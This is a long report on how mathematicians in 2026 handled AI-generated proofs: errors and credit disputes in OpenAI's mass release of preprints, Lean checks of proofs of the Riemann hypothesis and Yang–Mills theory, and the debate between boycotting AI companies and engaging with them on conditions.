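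An OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that the company welcomes scrutiny, tries to correct errors promptly and withdraws papers it cannot repair, and that this process is iterative, as with other research manuscripts. This is a fair description of how preprints work, but a human author would rarely post hundreds at once and leave other people to look for the errors.

Three withdrawals out of 722 is a small share, but people had read little of the release by then. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, an AI system that referees papers. OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems, including the four-dimensional Kakeya problem, which concerns how small a set can be if it contains a line segment in every direction. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions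 survived revision. The preprints probably come from the October release, since it includes papers on several of the same subjects.

All eleven papers had problems as written, but their theorems held up. These findings can't safely be extended to the whole release, because eleven papers on famous problems are not a random sample.

The same paper gives a reason not to rely on an ordinary chatbot as a referee. GPT-6 Pro had repaired an AI-assisted proof of a conjecture from 2022, and three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found an error that invalidated the proof.

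The best-confirmed result is the 7/8 theorem on the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI has a Lean proof of it, and someone outside the company had replicated the check by October 10. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University and Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech, whose techniques the proof partly uses, were among the number theorists who worked through the argument, according to Quanta Magazine. Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". The Unique Games proof has also been formalized in Lean, and specialists can explain it.

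In Xie's survey, the result on Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers had much weaker support, since neither its manuscript nor the two other new manuscripts it depends on had a Lean proof. Some of the other unformalized results would be tedious to check. One topology result involves about 1,700 lines of calculation, and OpenAI supplied no code for it, although the paper has a section on reproducibility.

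### What became of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He published about 17 million lines of Lean code, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks is probably more than humans have ever written. He also published a four-page note, but no paper, explaining that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

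The checks took about a day. Andrew Sutherland of MIT and Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon independently compiled the code. On November 21, the Lean and Mathlib communities reported that two separate tools had matched the proved theorem to the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's standard library. That statement predates any proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit this one. Several independently written checkers also accepted the proof, which makes a bug in Lean's kernel a very unlikely explanation. The communities certified the classical hypothesis, but Alpöge's code also proves a generalization to a family of related functions, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

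The full hypothesis immediately implies OpenAI's weaker theorem about the zeta function, so the theorem would stand even if OpenAI's proof had a gap.

Alpöge's proof does not seem to be an extension of OpenAI's. Torres reports that Terence Tao, after a first look, thought it drew on much of arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a vast set of links between number theory and other fields. Alpöge had guided Claude for months, and Anthropic had been working on the problem before October. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), published on August 10, describes a failed attempt by an unreleased Claude model that still improved a bound on how many zeros lie on the line.

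OpenAI's theorem still has value after the later proof. Mathematicians can read the argument for it, and Radziwiłł said in October that "the vast majority" of the hypothesis's consequences already follow from this weaker result.

On the same day as Alpöge's attempt appeared, Ravi Vakil, a member of the advisory group AGMAI, posted another, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems found with the help of AI models. Those reports show how much faster readers with AI can now find apparent errors in a long manuscript, but they don't settle whether Masullo's draft can be repaired.

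### The Yang–Mills proof

OpenAI announced another major proof on October 26, separate from the 722 manuscripts. It concerns quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. The proof shows that a version of the theory without matter exists as a well-defined mathematical object in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize Problem. The other half, the "mass gap", is to prove that the lightest particle in the theory has positive mass, and it was still open in late November.

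OpenAI took this result to five outside experts before making the proof public. The physicist David Gross chaired the committee, and its members included Arthur Jaffe, who had argued with Thurston about standards of proof three decades earlier. On November 3, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions in the Lean code matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

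In their statement of November 25, Douglas and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee had to devise stronger tests, and it accepted the result after OpenAI's submission passed them. The episode is still the clearest example so far of a valid Lean proof that didn't quite support the announcement, and a reader who had only run the code would not have noticed the gap.

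The committee also found that "the earlier work on which the construction rests is not properly credited". In its statement, it doesn't name that work or accuse OpenAI of leaving it out on purpose. The finding is more credible because these experts had agreed to help with the release and had just accepted the mathematics, so they had no obvious reason to be hostile.

Some people had criticized the committee for withholding OpenAI's material during the review. Its members replied that the weak theorem and the missing credit showed why a short, fixed delay was useful. But they decided that physicists needed to discuss such a policy openly, and they released the remaining material at once, marked as unassessed.

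### Complaints about credit

The most serious accusation predates the October release and concerns the ten results from August. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University argues that OpenAI effectively plagiarized him. OpenAI's result on packing balls in spaces of a thousand or more dimensions depends on an argument that Miller and a collaborator published in 2016, but OpenAI presented the argument as its own. Miller considers the failure to give credit deliberate and systematic.

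Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, was also unhappy, but he blamed a "big PR machine" at OpenAI for making the result on nonsofic groups sound as impressive as possible. He thought the company's mathematicians had done their best to credit earlier ideas in the paper. OpenAI's claim of a decade without progress was misleading because the proof built on recent papers, and the company later changed the wording.

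An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company took responsibility for correctness and was "meeting the same standards generally expected of human mathematicians". The company planned small updates to the paper that week. This answer is too generous to OpenAI. Mathematicians sometimes forget citations and add them later, but they are supposed to search the literature before announcing that nobody has made progress.

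Xie's survey is again the best evidence on credit for the October manuscripts. For ten of the 38 families, it lists a closely related earlier work that OpenAI didn't cite or didn't discuss. Some of these cases are weak. One of the works is a preprint from September, and the comparison with another was incomplete. Xie also relied on AI for the initial literature search. There is no comparable figure for papers by humans.

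Two cases are harder to excuse. The manuscript on the Vlasov–Maxwell equations, which describe a hot, electrically charged gas, uses an idea related to work by Cheverry and Ibrahim. OpenAI's published summary of the model's reasoning cites that work six times, but the manuscript never cites it. The summary for a manuscript on spin glasses, a type of disordered magnet, names two earlier papers that the manuscript also leaves out. The model evidently had these sources available, so OpenAI cannot explain the omissions by saying that the model rediscovered the ideas. Only ten summaries are public, so two mismatches are worrying.

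Another manuscript, on the Kakeya problem in four dimensions, credits one of OpenAI's own papers for a lemma that comes from an outside paper of 2026. This error and the irrelevant citations that Moshkovitz found in the Unique Games paper suggest that nobody checked the references carefully. AGMAI had asked for a literature search before publication. OpenAI promised better citations in future releases, but it would also have to correct the October papers to credit the people they left out.

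### How soon checking could catch up

Two formalizations this autumn were far larger than any that OpenAI's October release is likely to need. In one of them, Anthropic produced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September, 13 million lines long. Dozens of agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days, according to the company's November post *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. When Buzzard tried to compile it, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores.

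About 420 of OpenAI's manuscripts had no complete Lean proof in early October. If they average 60 pages, which is only a guess, they total roughly 25,000 pages, and a team would need 40 days to formalize them at the speed of the company Axiom Math. In October, Axiom formalized the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof fills about 15,000 pages. Its report *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* puts the time at 24 days, or about 625 pages a day.

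The real time would probably be longer. Mathematicians had spent decades correcting the proof of the classification, whereas many of the October manuscripts are new and hard to read, and depend on advanced theories that Mathlib doesn't yet contain. The 50 theorems from the *Annals* give some idea of how many proofs AI systems would fail to formalize. By October 2, Axiom's system had formalized proofs of 40 of them, and no other system had formalized any of the remaining ten.

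Most of the release could therefore have Lean proofs within months if somebody paid for the work. OpenAI is the obvious candidate, but its progress by mid-November was apparently slow. The company may have had other priorities, or some of the proofs may contain gaps that stop the model from formalizing them. If there are such gaps, the manuscripts that still lack Lean code are less reliable than the rest. As formalization gets cheaper, the lack of a Lean proof becomes a stronger reason to suspect a gap.

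Confirming the statements could take longer than producing the proofs. The Yang–Mills committee needed about a month for one theorem. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easy to confirm because Mathlib already had it. The statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anybody who claimed to have checked the hardest ones carefully. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it.

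Most of OpenAI's statements should be easier than that. If each of the 290 theorems with Lean code took an expert one working day, ten experts could finish in about six weeks. They would need to come from many fields and, like the people who read the proofs, would get little credit.

### The AHM's charge

In its October 7 statement, the AHM accused OpenAI of disregarding the norms that keep mathematics trustworthy and ethically researched. The evidence supports only part of the charge about trustworthiness. A formalized theorem whose statement someone has confirmed is more trustworthy than most published mathematics, even if its authors ignored the profession's customs. The complaint is fair for the manuscripts without Lean proofs. Although OpenAI warned readers about them and corrected errors quickly, it published them before anyone had checked them properly and left much of the checking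 to others.

The AHM has a stronger case on ethics, at least on credit. OpenAI's results had problems with credit in August, September and October, and the Yang–Mills committee found them again in November. The company had plenty of warning after August, so this is a pattern of carelessness, but the pattern doesn't prove the deliberate misconduct that Miller alleges. OpenAI could very easily add the missing references to the Vlasov–Maxwell and spin-glass papers by copying them from its own reasoning summaries.

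## Should mathematicians refuse to work with AI companies or set conditions?

By early December 2026, some mathematicians had been refusing to work with AI companies, and others setting conditions, for about three months. Members of the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) had refused since September to work with any commercial AI company, and in October the association urged everyone else to stop working with OpenAI. The advisory group AGMAI, and later several other academics, instead advised OpenAI and pressed it for better terms. So far, engagement has brought in more money and improved how OpenAI releases its results, but neither approach has persuaded the companies to stop testing unreleased models on open problems.

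### What mathematicians give the companies

The fullest argument for refusal is still an August essay by Tasmin Chu, the Caltech doctoral student. Chu argues that AI companies depend on mathematicians to validate proofs, certify write-ups and give the products "soft power and cultural prestige". Chu therefore tells colleagues to turn down jobs, internships, unpaid checking, free subscriptions and research partnerships. Chu thinks a company in such a partnership pays a large sum to extract prestige from somebody else's project.

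*As mathematicians grapple with AI, divisions are multiplying* (Allison, 2026) quotes Joshua Grochow, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, on why the prestige is worth paying for. He says the companies' sales pitch is that they have solved mathematics, the hardest intellectual task there is, and can therefore solve everything. Few customers can judge a proof, but they can recognize a famous prize. In late July, Jacob Tsimerman announced that he was joining OpenAI a few hours after he received a Fields Medal at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia. One mathematics professor, speaking off the record, called this a "dick move".

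Tsimerman has written at length about his fear that AI could wipe out humanity, and he said he would work on OpenAI's safety team. If he is right about the danger, anything useful he does there could matter far more than the prestige he brings to OpenAI. Chu agrees that more people should work on AI safety, but wants them to take an adversarial stance and doubts that the companies' own safety teams do more good than harm. The AHM's pledge makes no exception for safety work, which is odd because the association lists "the threat of unfettered AI growth" among its concerns.

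Refusal might also be wrong if it deprived the public of something important. Chu answers with three cases from Marcel Goh, a doctoral student at McGill University. A doctor has an AI tool that lets her diagnose twice as many patients, and more accurately. An office worker could use AI to produce twice as much with the same effort, and a digital artist could use it to finish a week's work in a day. Goh thinks the doctor would be unethical not to use the tool, but he is much less sure about the other two. Chu compares most mathematicians to the office worker and the artist, because pure mathematics rarely affects anyone except other mathematicians. Chu allows for exceptions, such as work on correcting errors in quantum computers.

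These cases are about using AI, which is a separate question from helping the companies that sell it. The doctor can use her diagnostic tool and still decline to appear in the manufacturer's advertisement. Goh's argument therefore applies more to the AHM's optional promise to do research without AI than to its compulsory ban on company work.

### What they can still withhold

When Chu wrote the essay, an untrained person who typed "Do a breakthrough!" into a chatbot would plausibly have gotten nowhere. Two months later OpenAI reported that a single agent answering a single prompt had produced almost every result in its October release. Outside mathematicians can no longer gain much by refusing to help with the search for proofs. They can't withhold their past work either, because their papers and lists of open problems are already online. The companies still need mathematicians on staff,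 such as Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, but only a few.

The weak theorem that the Yang–Mills committee caught shows that OpenAI still needs outside experts to judge and explain its results. Many of the written proofs are also hard for outsiders to follow. Justin Solomon of MIT said on a podcast that he had given up on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof within its first few pages, according to 凤凰网's *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷* (2026). On October 26, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described the company's newest manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and said OpenAI had asked outside experts to organize groups to understand them.

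This need gives mathematicians less power than it seems to. If number theorists refuse to explain an AI proof, the company still has its theorem and the publicity, and the people who suffer are other number theorists and their students. A boycott can't prevent basic checking either, since anyone can run published Lean code without working for the company. Mathematicians can do the most damage by refusing to vouch for the company's papers, because it can hire people to tidy them up but can't produce an independent expert willing to endorse them.

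### Can a thousand people make a boycott work?

Chu compares mathematicians to workers who form unions and punish "scabbing", the practice of working through a strike. A strike succeeds if the employer can't replace the strikers. Suppose 100 people in the world are qualified to judge a certain theorem. If 95 of them refuse to work with OpenAI, it can still form a committee of five. Finding four outside experts to explain each of the 372 result families would be harder, because OpenAI would have 1,488 places to fill. A partial boycott can therefore slow a large programme of explanation, but it is unlikely to stop a company from finding reviewers for its most famous results. Five prominent experts joined the Yang–Mills review within weeks of the AHM's appeal.

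The AHM had 1,008 members at the latest known count. Nobody knows exactly how many research mathematicians there are, but the AHM's membership is about 3% the size of the American Mathematical Society's, which is roughly 30,000. That proportion might matter less than it appears to, because prestige is so unevenly distributed. If the 25 medallists who wrote the declaration all publicly refused to advise or promote AI companies, it would probably hurt the companies more than the refusal of a thousand people they had never planned to approach. The medallists didn't promise to do this, and Martin Hairer, who signed the declaration, later joined AGMAI.

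A public pledge makes refusal easier for each person. A mathematician whom OpenAI asks for a favour can cite the pledge instead of justifying a personal refusal, and can see that hundreds of others have signed it too. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) says that both individual action and large-scale coordination are necessary. But its commitments apply as soon as somebody joins, however few colleagues do the same. The AHM could have offered a conditional version that took effect only after, say, 5,000 people had signed. Nobody would then have had to turn down an opportunity as part of a boycott that was too small to work.

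The AHM could reply that its members don't want to be complicit in what the industry does, which is a reason to refuse even if nobody else refuses. This position is coherent, but it gives no reason to expect the companies to change.

Chu proposes a different kind of coordination, in which a field decides collectively whether to use AI on a problem, much as astronomers pool their money for a telescope. In Chu's hypothetical example, a field has worked on a famous conjecture for 80 years and goes ahead with AI because 60% of its mathematicians want to. But no field of mathematics has a way to hold such a vote, and anyone with an AI subscription could ignore the result. Chu also admits to having no coherent theory of why beating a rival to a theorem is worse with AI than without it.

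Young mathematicians lose the most by abstaining. A tenured professor who joins the AHM may lose some consulting fees, but a doctoral student who joins gives up any job or internship at an AI company and may then find that no university is hiring. Students who also give up AI in their research risk more. Chu describes an unfinished project that would take another person three to six months and about 70 pages to write up, and guesses that a leading model could do it for about $200 if given the strategy. A friend of Chu's who works as a software engineer says he could not keep his job without ChatGPT. Mathematicians have more freedom to work without AI than he does, though those without permanent jobs have less than their tenured colleagues.

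### The case for setting conditions

Chu concedes that OpenAI and similar companies will use their models to prove new results whatever mathematicians do, and wants mathematicians to campaign for regulation. People who favour engagement expect the same thing. If hundreds more results are coming anyway, they would rather influence how the papers are written, when they appear and who pays for the work of understanding them. This was much of Hairer's reason for joining AGMAI.

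Mathematicians can get some of the benefits of AI without working with an AI company. Miek Messerschmidt, a senior lecturer at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, told Allison that he gave Claude a problem that had stumped him and had a solution within 30 minutes. He was relieved to get out of a dead end, but also disconcerted. A member of the AHM outside the AI-free caucus could have done the same. Working with a company offers more only when it gives its partners money, computing or models that others can't get.

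Mathematicians could also use AI in a way that depends less on the companies. In March, Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI*, called on mathematicians to engage actively with the technology, but also to safeguard their intellectual autonomy and build infrastructure designed for academic needs. The Leiden Declaration likewise aimed to level the playing field between universities and companies, as Scientific American put it. The AHM should have little objection to this approach, because its ban covers only commercial companies. But while universities can afford to run modest models and maintain Lean libraries, training a model as strong as OpenAI's would cost far more than any mathematics programme has to spend.

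### The Harvard summit and the mathematical societies

The Harvard summit took place on October 22 and 23, two weeks after the AHM's appeal. Its 32 participants, some from industry, split into five working groups on the evaluation and publication of research, coordinated action, open-source tools, formalization, and collaboration between universities and AI labs. A similar summit in September had dealt with doctoral education.

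Participants firmly favored engagement. Harvard CMSA recommends partnerships with industry and government, which it expects to advance AI safety as well as discovery and human understanding. Departments should make it easier to move between sectors through flexible leave, joint appointments and a regular supply of internships. A student who had taken the AHM's pledge would have to turn down an internship at an AI lab.

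For people who want to abstain, Harvard CMSA also asks the community to maintain opportunities to contribute that "do not depend on the use of AI tools". If departments acted on this, it would be easier to join the AI-free caucus. But the top recommendations don't name anything a company could do that would end a partnership, which is not very surprising because some of those present came from industry. Neither the thirty-two people at the two-day meeting nor the AHM's thousand members can speak for the profession.

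Mathematical societies have mostly favoured setting conditions over refusing to work with AI companies. The International Mathematical Union and other societies that endorsed the Leiden Declaration backed its advice to be selective about partnerships. No major society appears to have endorsed the AHM's call to stop working with OpenAI.

It is hard to know what most mathematicians want. AGMAI's survey asked only how companies should release results, and there seems to be no representative survey of how many mathematicians use AI in research or would support a boycott. A national society could find out within weeks by surveying a random sample of its members.

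### What engagement has produced

The largest gain from working with AI companies is money. On October 15 the Simons Foundation (2026), a major private funder of mathematics, announced a $15 million effort to help mathematicians cope with the rapid rise of AI. OpenAI pledged $5 million of this. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026), the total is a mix of money and resources that will support workshops, conferences and other activities where researchers can assess AI results and develop standards for reviewing them. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI is providing models and computing on top of its $5 million, whereas Anthropic's $5 million includes computing and access to Claude. The foundation itself would then be contributing about $5 million.

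The Simons Foundation will choose the recipients from proposals. This is almost exactly what AGMAI had asked for, and it settles a question OpenAI left open on October 6.

The amount is substantial for mathematics. If an expert costs $100 an hour and needs 100 hours to absorb each of the 372 result families, reading the whole October release would cost about $3.7 million, which OpenAI's contribution would cover. If every family took as much effort as the Unique Games proof may have taken, with four experts spending 120 hours each, the cost would be almost $18 million, more than the entire programme. The sum is small for OpenAI, whose executives say the computing for the Navier–Stokes proof alone cost millions of dollars.

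Hardly any of this money can have reached mathematicians yet. On October 19 the Simons Foundation invited applications for its *Targeted Grants to Math+AI Institutes* (2026), apparently as part of the same effort, with a deadline of December 1. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI has also promised its own workshops and programmes but had not set dates for them by mid-October. Workshops can help the students who attend, but they do not replace salaries.

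The researchers who receive foundation support will also get AI tools and computing from both companies. EconoTimes does not mention access to unreleased models, which was AGMAI's real complaint. On October 28, Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) named 20 partner organizations in a programme that gives researchers in mathematics and other subjects free use of Claude. Such offers help departments with little money. They also illustrate Chu's point about prestige, because Anthropic could publish a list of respectable partners.

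OpenAI has also changed how it releases results. For its October 26 announcement of three discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics, it asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" for the new papers. OpenAI says its process is evolving in response to feedback from academics, and that the experts advised three different release strategies. This was a clear improvement on publishing 722 manuscripts in one evening. The Yang–Mills review seems to have been part of the new approach, and the flaws it uncovered might otherwise have gone unnoticed for some time.

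But advisers don't always agree. In late October AGMAI pressed OpenAI to stop holding back a result, while the Yang–Mills committee defended a short delay for its own review. A company that consults several groups can follow whichever advice suits it and still claim to have listened. Engagement has also achieved nothing on AGMAI's first request, that companies stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. OpenAI announced its three new discoveries less than four weeks after that request, and in November Anthropic's unreleased model proved the Riemann hypothesis.

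### What refusal has produced

The clearest success for refusal was OpenAI's withdrawal from the Caltech Mathathon, which came before the AHM had announced itself. A small group won quickly because it was objecting to a publicity event on its own campus, and a sponsor gets little good publicity from an event that causes a public quarrel. The students, who had wanted the event, lost a sponsor.

The AHM has fewer visible results so far. Nobody seems to have publicly left a job or an advisory role at OpenAI because of its appeal, although a mathematician could have declined a consulting offer without saying so publicly. No journal or department is known to have adopted an AHM policy, and the working groups do not appear to have published any proposals yet. The volunteers have had only three months to write them. The proposals could help young mathematicians more than the boycott does, particularly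 if they led hiring committees to value work done without AI.

The AHM has had some effect on OpenAI's reputation. When the company pledged its $5 million, Euronews ran the headline *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026), with the AHM's sentence that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done" directly beneath it. This coverage made a donation that might have passed for generosity look like damage control.

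The AHM can't take much credit for the workshop money, because OpenAI promised it on October 6, the day before the AHM's statement. The medallists' declaration and the wider anger in September came earlier and may well have influenced that promise, but no one can separate the effect of those who refused from the effect of those who negotiated. Each group probably helped the other. A company has more reason to satisfy its advisers when a thousand of their colleagues refuse to talk to it at all.

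Both groups could use this better than they do. Because the AHM has set no conditions for ending its boycott, OpenAI can't gain anything by compromising with it. AGMAI has published detailed requests but no deadline and no consequence for ignoring them. Its nine members could announce that they will publicly resign if, for example, OpenAI makes another mass release without publishing the prompts and the number of comparable failures. OpenAI could easily meet those two requests, and it would find the resignations of nine well-known members hard to explain.
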